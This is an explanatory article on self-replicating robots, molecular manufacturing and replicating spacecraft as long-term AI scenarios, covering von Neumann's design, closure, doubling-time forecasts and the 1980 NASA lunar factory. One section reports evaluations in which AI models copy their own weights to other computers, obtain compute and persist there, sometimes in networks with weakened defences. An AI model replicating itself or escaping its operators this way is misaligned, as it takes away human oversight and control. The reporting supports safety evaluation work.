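# Self-replicating robots and other long-term AI scenarios: what they depend on and how uncertain they are

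## The scenarios and the terms needed to discuss them

A self-replicating machine is a machine, or a group of machines, that builds a working copy of itself that can also build further copies. Living things do this, but engineers have managed it only on a very small scale. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of the field, reports replicators made of LEGO parts that ran in the laboratory. Several long-term scenarios about artificial intelligence (AI) suppose much larger versions, none of which exists, in which factories, molecular machines or spacecraft multiply without human labour. These scenarios come up in forecasts about AI because the speed at which machines could multiply would limit how fast even a very capable AI could change the physical world.

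A factory that opened in 2026 gives an idea of how far robots are from replicating themselves. In April, the California robotics company 1X opened a plant in Hayward to build Neo, a humanoid robot for household chores. 1X (2026) reported more than 200 staff and a capacity of 10,000 robots a year. The company makes an unusually large share of the parts itself, including motors, batteries, transmissions and sensors, but the computer inside each robot comes from the chip company Nvidia. The Los Angeles Times (2026), in *Robotics startup plans to build 10,000 home robots in California*, reported that the plant does not use Neos to build Neos, although the founder calls that the long-term goal, and that 1X's video of the production line "features a lot of people".

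Replacing those people would be the smaller part of making a factory that can build its successor unaided. Even if Neos took over all 200 jobs, the Hayward plant would still make Neos, not factories. To build another factory, it would also need machines that make coil-winding machines, copper and electricity, someone or something to construct the building, and either its own chip plant or a steady supply of chips.

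### Three scenarios

Self-replicating industry on Earth would consist of mines, power stations, factories and robots that together make everything needed to build more of them. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes a whole set of factories that replicates. Each factory makes parts for machines that make parts for other machines, and only the whole set can copy itself. This is probably a better picture of "self-replicating robots" than a humanoid robot assembling a copy of itself. Most of the equipment already exists in some form, with people running it, so engineers and economists have been able to analyse this scenario in more detail than the other two.

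Molecular manufacturing is a proposal for machines the size of molecules that place atoms or molecules at chosen positions. Freitas and Merkle use the term "molecular assembler" for a manufacturing system that works with this precision. A single assembler would handle an amount of matter too small to see, so useful output would require enormous numbers of assemblers, which the proposal would produce by having them copy themselves. Forethought treats such machines as a possible last stage of industrial growth, reasoning that small things, such as bacteria, replicate faster than large ones.

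Self-replicating spacecraft would carry the process to other stars. *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, defines them as machines that land in a new star system, build copies of themselves from local materials and launch the copies onward at a large fraction of the speed of light. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away, so engineers on Earth could not guide a repair or send a missing part in time to help.

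### From von Neumann to AGI

The idea of self-replicating machines is centuries older than any engineering work on them. Freitas and Merkle retell a story in which Queen Christina of Sweden heard Descartes describe the human body as a machine and asked him how machines could reproduce. The mathematician John von Neumann gave the first detailed answer in lectures in 1948 and 1949, with a design that combined a constructor, a copier, a controller and an encoded description of the whole (*Self-Reference in Large Language Models*, 2026). In 1980 a NASA summer study applied the idea to a factory on the Moon that would use lunar soil to extend and copy itself. Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) applied it to molecular-scale machines.

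This earlier work was mostly about whether and how a machine could copy itself. A group of analyses from 2025 and 2026 assumes that AI will supply the control and the skill, and estimates how fast the machines could then multiply. The group includes Forethought's note and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which allows that the robot population might double within months. The most recent is *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving. It calculates from American industrial statistics that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. The speed of replication is easier to quantify than whether it is possible, but every estimate depends on an assumption about AI that the calculations do not test.

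### AGI and full automation

That assumption is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the cognitive work that humans do, at a competitive cost. This definition follows Binder. The cost condition matters because an AI that plans a production line as well as an engineer, but costs fifty times the engineer's salary, would not replace the engineer. By this standard Binder judged the systems of August 2026 "not close to AGI", even though they had begun to produce original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics, and researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. The only direct evidence he offers for this judgement is weak: he tried to automate his own job and failed. Others set the threshold for AGI higher or lower, so a date for AGI means little unless one knows which definition is being used.

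Full automation is a stronger condition, in which machines do all the cognitive and physical work that production needs. Production here means activities such as mining, construction, machining and assembly. Binder points out that doctors, lawyers and babysitters could all still be human without slowing industrial growth.

Binder and Forethought disagree about how soon full automation would follow AGI. Binder thinks the two are close. He argues that an AI that could do every job a person can do remotely would already have mastered spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control, and so could operate a robot. He also argues that the machinery already exists, because people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. Forethought expects physical work to be automated later than cognitive work, because recordings of physical tasks are expensive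 to gather and because robots, unlike software, take years to produce in the millions. It describes an interim period of AGI without full automation, in which AI directs human labourers who wear cameras and microphones and receive advice as they work.

Binder makes a good argument about control, since a machine under competent direction can clearly do skilled work. But the machines would still have to be put in place, and Binder himself expects that the economy's total output would take several years to double after AGI arrived. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it looks, though it is reason enough to keep the two terms separate.

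### Doubling times

A doubling time is the time a growing quantity takes to become twice as large. Ten doublings increase it by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Forethought reports that the number of robots in the world most recently doubled in six years, and tentatively estimates a doubling time of about one year for robots that build robots. A thousandfold increase would take about 60 years at the first rate and 10 years at the second. In those 10 years, a population that doubles every six years would slightly more than triple.

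Small changes in the estimate thus change the result by decades, and the estimate is uncertain. An appendix to the same note concludes that the initial doubling time would be on the order of "a few years". If it were three years, the thousandfold increase would take 30 years.

The growth rates already observed span an even wider range. Denain and Rivière (2026) measured the growth in yearly production of several kinds of robot between 2022 and 2025 in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI. The table sets two of their figures beside the two from Forethought. The last three columns are calculated from these figures by simple arithmetic.

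| Quantity | Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth in ten years | Time to grow about a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots produced per year (Denain and Rivière) | 6 months | 300% | about 1,000,000-fold | 5 years |
| Robots that build robots, estimate (Forethought) | 1 year | 100% | 1,024-fold | 10 years |
| All robots in the world, latest doubling (Forethought) | 6 years | 12% | 3.2-fold | 60 years |
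| Robotic arms produced per year (Denain and Rivière) | about 8 years | 9% | 2.3-fold | 82 years |

The top row shows how extrapolating a growth rate can mislead. Manufacturers built roughly 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and ten more years at that growth rate would bring production to about 17 billion a year, or about two new robots annually for every person alive. Denain and Rivière call the trend probably anomalous, because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing rather than for work. A doubling time describes how fast something grew over a stated period, or would grow under stated assumptions, and growth may not continue at that rate.

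The same arithmetic can also give the growth rate needed to reach a given number by a given date. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) calculates that the stock of humanoid robots would have to grow by 73.5 per cent every year from 2025 to match the number of people by 2050. At that rate, the stock would double about every 15 months, or about twenty times in 25 years.

### Conditional forecasts

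Nearly all the figures in this field are conditional forecasts, which estimate what would happen if a stated condition were met, but not how likely that condition is.

Denain and Rivière's report makes a conditional forecast. It supposes a leap in ability, after which robots can do most manual tasks and demand for them surges at the end of 2027. They estimate that the world could then clearly be producing humanoids at a rate of 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030. A rate of 5 to 10 million looks plausible to them if suppliers of precision gears expand aggressively, and anything above 15 million would take unusual luck. A reader who thinks the leap will not come before 2040 can still accept these estimates. The report also assumes that human workers and managers run the factories throughout, and it mostly leaves out the help that robots might give in building robots. It therefore forecasts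 fast ordinary manufacturing, and self-replication would need a separate forecast.

Binder's yearly doubling is also conditional on machines being able to do all the work of production. On the timing of AGI, he writes only that no one knows whether it will come in 2030 or 2050. The Epoch AI essay explicitly recommends this approach, in which researchers choose one technology, fix some assumptions about the AI available, and only then work out how hard the technology would be. This lets people who disagree about AI argue usefully about factories or spacecraft. The weakness is that people can repeat a figure without its condition, turning "output would double every year if machines did all the work" into "output will double every year".

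*When will androids outnumber humans?* answers its title question with "a hierarchy of conditions rather than a single date", because the events people group together can happen separately. Robots might learn to run their own production while they are still few, or they might outnumber people through conventional manufacturing on a huge scale, without any self-replication.

### Speculative, impossible, unlikely

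A scenario is speculative if it needs at least one capability that nobody has demonstrated. The term doesn't indicate whether the scenario is physically possible or how likely it is, though people often use it as if it did.

An impossible scenario is one that physics rules out, such as a machine that makes copies of itself from nothing or a probe that outruns light. Critics have long argued that machine replication is also impossible. Freitas and Merkle record the argument that a machine can only build something simpler than itself, so cars, for example, could never build the assembly line that makes them. They reply that a fertilised human egg, a single cell, builds a body of trillions of cells. If organisms are a kind of machine, machine replication is possible in principle. Whether it is practical remains open, because cells replicate by chemistry in water, which is little evidence that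 steel, motors and silicon could do the same at a tolerable speed and cost.

Whether a scenario is speculative or relies on proven capabilities does not settle how likely it is. Binder remarks that AI's present achievements would have sounded like science fiction ten years ago. The idea of a machine producing an original proof of a long-standing open problem was speculative then, and it has since happened. Denain and Rivière cite a Ford plant in Louisville that switched from combustion to electric vehicles in eight to ten months, which shows that a car factory can be converted quickly. It is still very unlikely that every car factory in the world will convert to making humanoid robots next year.

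All three scenarios are speculative, but for different reasons. Self-replicating industry would need AGI, which does not yet exist by Binder's definition and in his judgement, and no factory yet runs and reproduces without people. The phrase "robots building robots" is already used for a plant that the Chinese manufacturer UBTECH opened in Liuzhou in September 2026. Robots there load and carry materials, but special-purpose machines and human workers still do much of the precision assembly, according to *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu* in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü. Molecular manufacturing would need a general-purpose assembler, its basic device, which has not been built. A self-replicating spacecraft would need most of what self-replicating industry on Earth needs, made small enough to launch, as well as a way to travel between stars and stop on arrival.

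## What makes a machine self-replicating

Von Neumann started from the objection that a machine can only build something simpler than itself. According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), he thought this was true of machines with too few parts, but that above some critical size a machine could build others as complex as itself, or more so. He never defined complexity precisely, and described it loosely as "the potentiality to do things". He designed a machine above the critical size that builds an exact copy of itself.

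### Von Neumann's scheme

The design starts from a list of elementary parts. Von Neumann imagined a practically unlimited supply of them floating in a large container, with the machine floating among them, picking them up and joining them together. The machine has four components:

- The constructor (A) reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from the surrounding parts.
- The copier (B) duplicates any description, without acting on what it contains.
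- The controller (C) starts the constructor and the copier in order and joins up the results.
- The description is a tape with instructions for building A, B and C.

Replication begins when the controller starts the copier, which produces a second tape. The controller then starts the constructor, which follows the instructions on one tape to assemble a new constructor, copier and controller. This new machine has no tape yet, so it can't build anything. The controller attaches the second tape to it and releases it, and the new machine can then repeat the same steps. Building first and copying afterwards works equally well, as long as both machines end up with a tape.

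The logic fits into a few lines. The draft paper *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (Doubrovinski, 2026) presents it in much the same form. Let d(X) be the description of a machine X, and let M be the constructor, copier and controller together.

- (A, d(X)) → X. Given a description of X, the constructor builds X.
- (B, d(X)) → d(X). Given a description of X, the copier makes another one.
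- (M, d(X)) → (X, d(X)). Given a description of X, the whole machine builds X and attaches the description to it.

X can be any machine that has a description, including M. The last line then becomes (M, d(M)) → (M, d(M)). The original machine and tape remain, so there are now two of each.

The scheme avoids an infinite regress that at first seems to make self-replication impossible. A complete machine includes its instruction tape, so if the constructor had to build the whole offspring from instructions, the tape would need a section describing the tape, then another describing that section, and so on. No finite tape would be long enough. Von Neumann's tape describes only the constructor, the copier and the controller. The copier makes the offspring's tape by duplicating the marks on the original, so it needs no description of the tape.

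The machine thus uses the tape twice, once as instructions and once as data. Similarly, a cook can follow a recipe to make bread or photocopy it without baking anything, and the recipe does not have to explain how to photocopy it. Living cells also use DNA in both ways. Some of their molecular machinery reads it to make proteins, and other machinery copies it before the cell divides. Von Neumann worked out the tape's two uses several years before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

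A replicator can also avoid the regress without a stored description, by inspecting its own structure and copying what it finds. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) mentions simulated replicators that do this. A factory that worked this way would have to measure all of its own parts, down to the circuits inside its chips, so using a stored description is probably easier.

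Von Neumann worked out the details for a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which each cell changes state according to a fixed rule that depends on its neighbours. His grid allowed 29 states per cell, and he died before anyone had completed a version that could run. Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento published the first full implementation in 1995, on a grid with 32 states. Their machine took up 6,329 cells and its tape 145,315. Making one copy took some 63 billion steps, or about two years on a computer running 1,000 steps a second. The parent did not return to its starting state, so it could make only one copy. Starting from one such machine, each round of copying would add only one more, and the population would double each round only if the parents kept making copies.

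The design and its later implementations showed that self-replication is logically possible. They provide much less evidence about the engineering, because parts on a grid never jam, wear out or run short, and they need no power.

### Construction and copying

Cotler and colleagues explain von Neumann's insistence on a machine that can build as a way to exclude things that multiply without one. Red dye spreads through a glass of water, for example, but they point out that nobody would call it a self-replicating organism.

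The mathematician Edward Moore proposed that a pattern on a grid counts as self-replicating if the grid eventually contains any number of separate copies of it, however large. Counting copies this way still includes trivial cases, such as a single black cell that turns its neighbours black. Doubrovinski calls this "infection" and thinks a good definition has to rule it out, because the grid's rule produces the copies and the cell contributes only its colour.

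A photocopied page or a computer file also relies on something else to copy it. The page does not contain the scanner, the toner or the paper for the copy, and the file does not contain the operating system that carries out the "copy" command. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang use both examples to stress the word "self".

Doubrovinski proposes to tell code from machine by altering an object and examining its offspring. If someone dents the casing of a von Neumann machine, the offspring's casing has no dent, because the constructor built it from the tape. If someone alters the tape, the offspring inherits the alteration and passes it on. The casing is therefore part of the machine, and the tape is code. On this definition, an object reproduces itself if it multiplies, if it divides into code and machine in this way, if one can work out the machine from the code, and if removing the machine stops the code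 from multiplying. The photocopied page fails the last condition. A doodle in its margin appears in every copy, so the page contains code, but it contains no machine whose removal would stop the photocopier from copying it.

On their own, von Neumann's components don't qualify as self-replicating either. A constructor given a tape that describes it will build a second constructor, but the second has no tape and can build nothing until someone supplies one. A copier can duplicate tapes indefinitely but never produces another copier. The definition is still provisional. Doubrovinski proves that it excludes infection and grids whose rules copy every pattern, but the claim that it includes von Neumann's complete machine rests on hypotheses that he states but does not prove.

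The difference between copying and constructing also matters for how far intelligence alone could take a machine. A system that can carry out every possible computation can't necessarily replicate, even though a program can print out its own source code. Cotler and colleagues show this with a grid on which a simulated computer can run any program, but its reading-and-writing head stops as soon as it reaches a cell that another head has used. The heads can't pass information to each other, and Cotler and colleagues prove that nothing on the grid can replicate in more than a trivial sense. A program there could print a perfect description of the computer without ever producing a second computer. They designed this grid for the purpose, and most of the natural examples, such as the Game of Life, allow both universal computation and replication. The result therefore shows that the two abilities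 are logically separate, but not how often a system has one without the other.

A replicator doesn't need to be a universal computer either. Christopher Langton designed a loop of 86 cells that carries a description of itself and uses it to replicate, and later researchers reduced the number to five. As replicators got smaller, more of the copying process was built into the rules of the grid.

### Hard cases

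Physical objects are harder to classify than patterns on a grid. A salt crystal growing in brine adds atoms in the same arrangement as those already in place, and a fragment that breaks off can start another crystal. But the crystal has no tape or constructor; atoms stick to its surface. There is nothing to separate in Doubrovinski's test, because the pattern passed to the new growth is the crystal's entire body. It is more natural to say that a crystal grows than that it replicates itself.

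A virus carries a description of itself in its genes, and mutations in them pass to its descendants. But it lacks most of the constructor. It depends on the ribosomes of the cell it infects to make its proteins, and it is inactive outside a cell. Some viruses meet Doubrovinski's last condition and others do not. Once inside a cell, the genetic material of poliovirus can start an infection without the rest of the virus, so removing the machine does not stop the copying. The bare genetic material of influenza cannot, because influenza has to bring its own copying enzyme. Few biologists would want to classify the two viruses differently for this reason. It seems better to say that both replicate inside cells, and that the cell does somewhat more for poliovirus than for influenza.

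A photocopier is clearly not self-replicating, because it has the equivalent of von Neumann's copier but no constructor. It can copy its own engineering drawings, but it can't build another photocopier from them.

A 3D printer that prints some of its own parts comes closer. It builds objects from a description, and an attached computer can copy that description. However, people have to supply the parts it cannot print, such as motors and electronics, and assemble the new printer. It is a partial constructor, a term that could cover a machine that makes only a few of its own brackets or one that makes nearly all of its parts.

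An entire economy is the most important case for self-replicating industry. The world economy has all of von Neumann's components, though they are scattered. Factories and building crews do the constructing. Drawings, software and manuals hold much of the description, and computers and printing presses copy it. Managers and engineers decide what gets done and when. Together, they make every kind of machine the economy uses, starting from ore, fuel, water and sunlight. The economy can therefore reasonably be called a self-replicating system, even though it usually grows instead of producing a separate offspring and part of its description exists only in the heads of skilled workers.

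If people count as part of the system, the claim holds, and the system has been replicating its machinery for centuries. Otherwise, the machinery needs an input that it can't make, much as a virus needs ribosomes. Self-replicating industry, in the sense that Forethought and Binder discuss, would require machines to take over the work that people now do in the system, but it would not require a new kind of object.

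### A matter of degree

The hard cases all come down to how much the machine does and how much its surroundings do for it. Chirikjian (2022), in *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, puts a number on this, which he calls the degree of self-replication:

degree of self-replication = complexity of the whole system ÷ complexity of the parts it starts from

If a robot made of 1,000 simple pieces can assemble a copy of itself from loose pieces, its degree of self-replication is 1,000. If a supplier delivers the same pieces already joined into four blocks of 250, the degree drops to 4, because the supplier has done most of the assembly, even though the finished robot is identical. Chirikjian suggests that a bacterium might score in the millions, since it builds itself from small molecules, and that the artificial replicators built up to 2022 might score in the tens or hundreds.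 The highest degree would belong to a system that gathered its own raw materials and made everything from them.

These figures are rough because the ratio depends on whether one measures complexity by the number of pieces, the energy or number of operations needed to make something, or the length of the computer program that would produce it. When the parts differ, Chirikjian prefers to divide by the complexity of the most complex one. This sharply lowers the score of any robot that is supplied with a ready-made microprocessor, because making a chip requires so much prior manufacturing. Other researchers have also preferred a scale to a yes-or-no definition, and Cotler and colleagues credit an earlier graded measure to Adams and Lipson.

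The ratio doesn't account for how neatly the parts are arranged. A robot can pick up parts from fixed positions more easily than it can find them scattered on the floor. Chirikjian measures this disorder by its entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible arrangement. If a part is equally likely to lie in any of eight orientations, its entropy, with logarithms to base 2, is three bits. Five such parts, lying independently, have a total of 15 bits, and a part that always arrives in the same orientation has none. If the part looks and works the same after a half turn, the eight orientations reduce to four, and the entropy falls to two bits. Engineers can therefore make replication easier without improving the robot, by designing more symmetrical parts or setting them out in rows.

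Even organisms need outside supplies to replicate. A bacterium in a laboratory dish stops multiplying when its broth runs out of nutrients such as amino acids, sugars and trace metals, or of water. Chirikjian recommends that designers treat computers and lasers as a robot's nutrients, supplying them from outside and letting the robot make the rest. Many machines that fail to replicate would then succeed, because they would be given parts they previously had to make. Saying that a machine replicates itself therefore means little without specifying what it is supplied with.

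### Laboratory demonstrations

People have been building physical replicators since at least the 1950s. Lionel and Roger Penrose made wooden blocks for this purpose. When someone shook the blocks along a track, loose ones hooked together in the same arrangement as a pair that was already joined. Homer Jacobson did something similar with a model railway. The builders had put nearly all the complexity into the parts and the track.

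*Self-reproducing machines* (2005), by Zykov and colleagues, described a robot made of four identical motorised cubes that gripped each other with electromagnets. It built a second four-cube robot in about two and a half minutes, taking cubes from places where the experimenters supplied them. *Robotic Self-Replication* (2007), by Lee and Chirikjian, described a physical demonstration that used parts simpler than complete robot modules. Replicating from simpler parts is harder because the robot has more to do.

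In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman and colleagues (2021) made small swimming clusters of frog cells and put them in a dish with loose cells. As they swam, the clusters swept the loose cells into piles, and piles that grew large enough developed into new swimming clusters. The process ran for a few generations at most, and the researchers had to supply fresh cells each time. The parent clusters only gathered the cells, which were already alive and carried their own genes and the machinery to use them.

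The most recent demonstration comes from Columbia University. In *Robotic Budding*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe this earlier work on electromechanical robots as largely limited to simulations or to structured surroundings that partly supported the robots. They wanted to do without such support. They designed a single module that has two triangular segments connected by two motorised joints, a battery, a small computer and five magnets at each end. Either end of a module can dock with either end of another, the kind of symmetry Chirikjian recommends because it removes many of the ways to join the parts wrongly. The team made two body shapes, a "trilobite" of three modules and a "seal" of five.

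In the seal experiment, an assembled parent started among five loose modules. An operator watched it and sent it one command at a time (forward, left or right) until its magnets caught the nearest module, then steered it to the next. Once the parent was pulling all five flat modules behind it, they folded into the shape of a second seal while still attached. The operator then triggered a programmed sequence in which the two bodies moved against each other until the magnets between them separated. Finally, the operator steered the new seal through several turns to show that it could move by itself. The trilobite went through the same process with three modules.

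The team writes the process as a small equation, in which O stands for the parent's original modules, E for the spare ones, and R for a robot made from a given set:

R(O) + E → R(O and E joined) → R(O) + R(E)

They also define an index of how cleanly the old and new modules separate, which is the number of original modules that end up in the parent plus the number of spare modules that end up in the offspring, divided by the total number of modules. For the seal, this is (5 + 5) ÷ 10, or 1. They compare the process to budding rather than cell division because the parent kept all its modules and the offspring consisted entirely of new ones. The index measures only where the modules end up, so it would have the same value if the operator had assembled the offspring by hand.

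Each body shape succeeded once. Zhang and colleagues present the work as preliminary and acknowledge its gaps. The person decided everywhere the robot went and judged by eye whether a module had docked. An offspring has the same hardware as its parent, but nobody has tested whether it can collect modules and produce a third robot, so the seal has not yet met the requirement that the copy can build further copies.

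In von Neumann's terms, the experiment shows part of what a constructor does. The operator served as the controller, and the parent neither read a description of a seal nor copied one for its offspring. The parts came with their motors, batteries and computers already inside. With the module as the unit of complexity, the seal's degree of self-replication is 5 and the trilobite's is 3. Both are low even compared with the tens or hundreds that Chirikjian suggested for earlier robots, although the count ignores the effort of finding scattered parts. The experiment also shows that the same module can be used to reproduce two different bodies without hardware changes, which is useful for later designs. It offers little evidence about factories, where most of the work would be making the modules.

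### Software that copies itself

While robots have struggled to assemble a handful of modules, AI programs have made rapid progress at copying themselves from one computer to another, which is a very different task. A large language model, the kind of AI behind current chatbots, consists mainly of a file of numbers called weights, together with ordinary software that runs it. Copying the file only requires writing it onto an existing storage device. No one has to mine, machine or assemble anything, and the copy is exact. Cotler and colleagues point out that self-copying programs in general duplicate a description, while the host system supplies the means of production. In this respect a self-copying AI is like a virus in a cell, except that the host's processors, memory and electricity supply came from factories.

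The AI itself does have to get access to another computer and start running there. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, tracks the skills this would take. The institute found that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on a set of 11 tests. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and had more trouble installing themselves on a new machine and staying there.

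The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* separately measures the skills a model would need to replicate itself. A high score on each skill does not imply success at the whole job. If a model got through each of four independent stages 60 per cent of the time, it would get through all four only 13 per cent of the time. The tasks were also simplified and run in controlled settings, and the institute considered the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It had no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

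The scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. In early 2025 the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. A model that succeeds on 7 per cent of its attempts would meet that threshold, since its chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is about 52 per cent. One group of tasks measures whether a copy can make a copy of its own, a requirement the Columbia team has yet to test. This group belongs to one of the stages the models had trouble with.

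Reviews of this evidence have reached different conclusions. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concluded that AI systems could not yet combine, over long periods and in real environments, the abilities needed to escape human control. In October, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found two studies of autonomous replication. It rated Pan and colleagues (2025) as weak evidence that models could replicate autonomously and Black and colleagues (2025), the paper behind RepliBench, as weak evidence that they could not. Neither study showed a model overcoming a realistic series of obstacles to replicate without help.

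Tests from 2026 have gone beyond component skills. In May, the research group Palisade reported that several models had followed instructions to copy their weights and supporting software to another computer in a test network, according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. The researchers had deliberately left weaknesses in the network. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who was not involved, said that a real company with even moderate monitoring would be a much harder target, and that sending 100 gigabytes across its network for each copy would be hard to miss.

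In October, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that AI models had replicated themselves from start to finish. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models did this in simplified tests from which Anthropic had removed some of the security steps, while models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, struggled to complete the process. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) reports that Anthropic nevertheless thinks small models may be only months away from replicating on small devices. Replication by small models would weaken O'Reilly's objection about size, because a smaller model is easier to send unnoticed and can run on many more machines.

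The October results therefore show that models can combine the separate steps, at least when the defences are weak. How they would do against good defences remains unclear. To find out, a test would need to include the security steps that were removed.

This is relevant to a self-replicating factory's controller, but it doesn't bring such a factory much closer. If someone developed an AI that could run a factory, people could copy it to every new factory with almost no effort, whereas human engineers take decades to raise and train. Von Neumann's tape, copier and controller would then all be easy to reproduce, and the constructor would remain the hard part. The software also depends on a constructor, because once copies of a program fill the computers they can reach, their number can grow only as fast as people or machines build more computers.

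## Which parts and materials a machine must make for itself

Closure is the degree to which a self-replicating system makes its own parts, materials, energy supply and instructions instead of receiving them from outside. Much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from the NASA summer study of 1980, whose proceedings Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) edited as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*. A system can have closure in one respect and lack it in another:

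- Materials closure means that the system can turn what lies around it, such as soil, ore and air, into every metal, glass and chemical it needs.
- Parts closure means that it can make and assemble every component of every machine it contains.
- Energy closure means that it can generate enough power, in the right form, to build a copy of itself.
- Information closure means that it can direct all of this work without instructions from outside.

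A factory with complete closure would still need sunlight and soil, as a tree does, but it would collect them itself, so nobody would have to send it anything.

Storing a factory's description, one part of information closure, has become much easier since 1980. The NASA team estimated that the description of its lunar factory would take up about 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a cheap memory card. It is still hard to write instructions that let a factory handle faults. Freitas and Merkle cite computer viruses as proof that a replicator can have complete information closure, but a virus has to control far less than a factory does.

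### Three tests

The NASA team proposed judging a design by whether the system can make every kind of part it contains, make enough of each, and make them fast enough.

Suppose a factory contains 10,000 ball bearings and has a machine that makes them. It can make this kind of part, but to copy itself it must also make enough of them, which means 10,000 for the copy plus those it needs for its own repairs. At 20 a day, the copy's bearings alone will take 500 days, which is too slow for a factory that is supposed to copy itself in a year. The designers can then allow more time, change the design or add a second bearing machine.

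Adding a machine to make one missing part can create a need for others. A machine that makes bearings needs grinding wheels, so the factory also needs equipment to make grinding wheels, and that equipment has parts of its own. Freitas and Merkle compare the task to writing a sentence that correctly states how many times it uses each letter, because every correction changes the counts.

The NASA team also gave a condition for this process to end. Let m be the average number of new kinds of part that the factory must add in order to make each kind already on its list. A factory that starts with 1,000 kinds then needs

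1,000 × (1 + m + m² + …) = 1,000 ÷ (1 − m)

kinds in total. If m is 0.5, the list ends at 2,000. If m is 0.9, it ends at 10,000, and if m is 1 or more, it never ends. The list must end somewhere, because existing machines came from other machines, of which there are finitely many kinds. That does not make it short, and the NASA team acknowledged that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown. Ellery (2016), in *Are self replicating machines feasible*, counts the tools as well as the parts they make, and concludes that designers would have to standardise parts as far as possible.

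### The lunar factory of 1980

The NASA team worked out two designs. In one, by von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, each factory would build three complete replicas and then switch to making products. Three generations would give 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 factories. In the other, a factory would grow outward from the landing site of a seed, its first set of machines. The seed would weigh 100 tonnes, very roughly what four Apollo missions could have carried to the Moon.

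After landing, robots would level the ground. Five paving robots would use focused sunlight to melt the soil into basalt slabs, forming a platform 120 metres across. Mining robots would dig a ring-shaped pit around the platform and deliver the soil. They would refill the inner edge of the pit with waste so that the factory could later expand over it. The chemical section would separate the minerals and extract useful elements with hydrofluoric acid. The fabrication section would cast parts from basalt, iron, steel, aluminium and magnesium and finish them with lasers. Robots would then assemble the parts into machines. A central computer would direct the work under a roof of solar cells.

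| Part of the seed | Estimated mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 |
| Solar roof | 22 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Assembly, storage, transport and repair | 6.1–7.2 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Navigation beacons | 1 |
| Parts fabrication | 0.1–20.4 |
| Total | 63.1–145.6 |

The design was so preliminary that its highest estimate for parts fabrication is about 150 times its lowest. The team chose 100 tonnes and a replication time of one year as trial values, then checked that its estimates were consistent with them. It called the figures crude and the design a proof of principle. The team's table also lists 3 tonnes for making electronics, in brackets, but the totals do not include it.

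Unpacking and setting up the seed would take one working year. After that, the factory would make 100 tonnes of its own components every working year. The study's growth table counts each working year as two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stand idle during the two-week lunar nights.

The team calculated growth in two ways. If every 100-tonne unit built its own copy, the number of units would double each working year. If all N existing units worked together on the next one, they would finish it in 1/N of a year, and the time needed to reach N units would be

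T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N.

This sum grows roughly as the natural logarithm of N, so the number of units would multiply by about 2.7 each working year instead of doubling. The difference becomes very large after a few decades.

| Working years | Calendar years | Yearly output if each unit copies itself (tonnes) | Yearly output if all units cooperate (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1,600 | 8,300 |
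| 10 | 20 | 51,200 | 1.2 million |
| 15 | 30 | 1.6 million | 184 million |
| 18 | 36 | 13 million | 3.7 billion |

Freitas and Gilbreath claim in their text that after 18 years the factory could be producing more than 4 billion tonnes a year, roughly the output of all human industry at the time. The figure in their table is 3.7 billion tonnes, and the 18 years are working years, which span 36 calendar years. The claim also assumes that the units cooperate perfectly. By the tenth working year, more than 12,000 units would have to work together to complete each new 100-tonne unit in about 40 minutes. If each unit only copied itself, output after 36 calendar years would be about 1/280 as large.

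For materials closure, Freitas and Zachary (1981) calculated how much lunar soil the factory would have to process. For each element, the kilograms of soil needed per kilogram of factory are

R = O ÷ (E × I),

where O is the element's share of the factory's mass, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which they took to be 0.93. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million of the soil. If copper wire accounted for 1 per cent of the factory, R would be about 750. For the same amount of aluminium, which makes up 6.8 per cent of the soil, R would be less than 0.2. The NASA design accordingly uses aluminium wire, with spun basalt as insulation.

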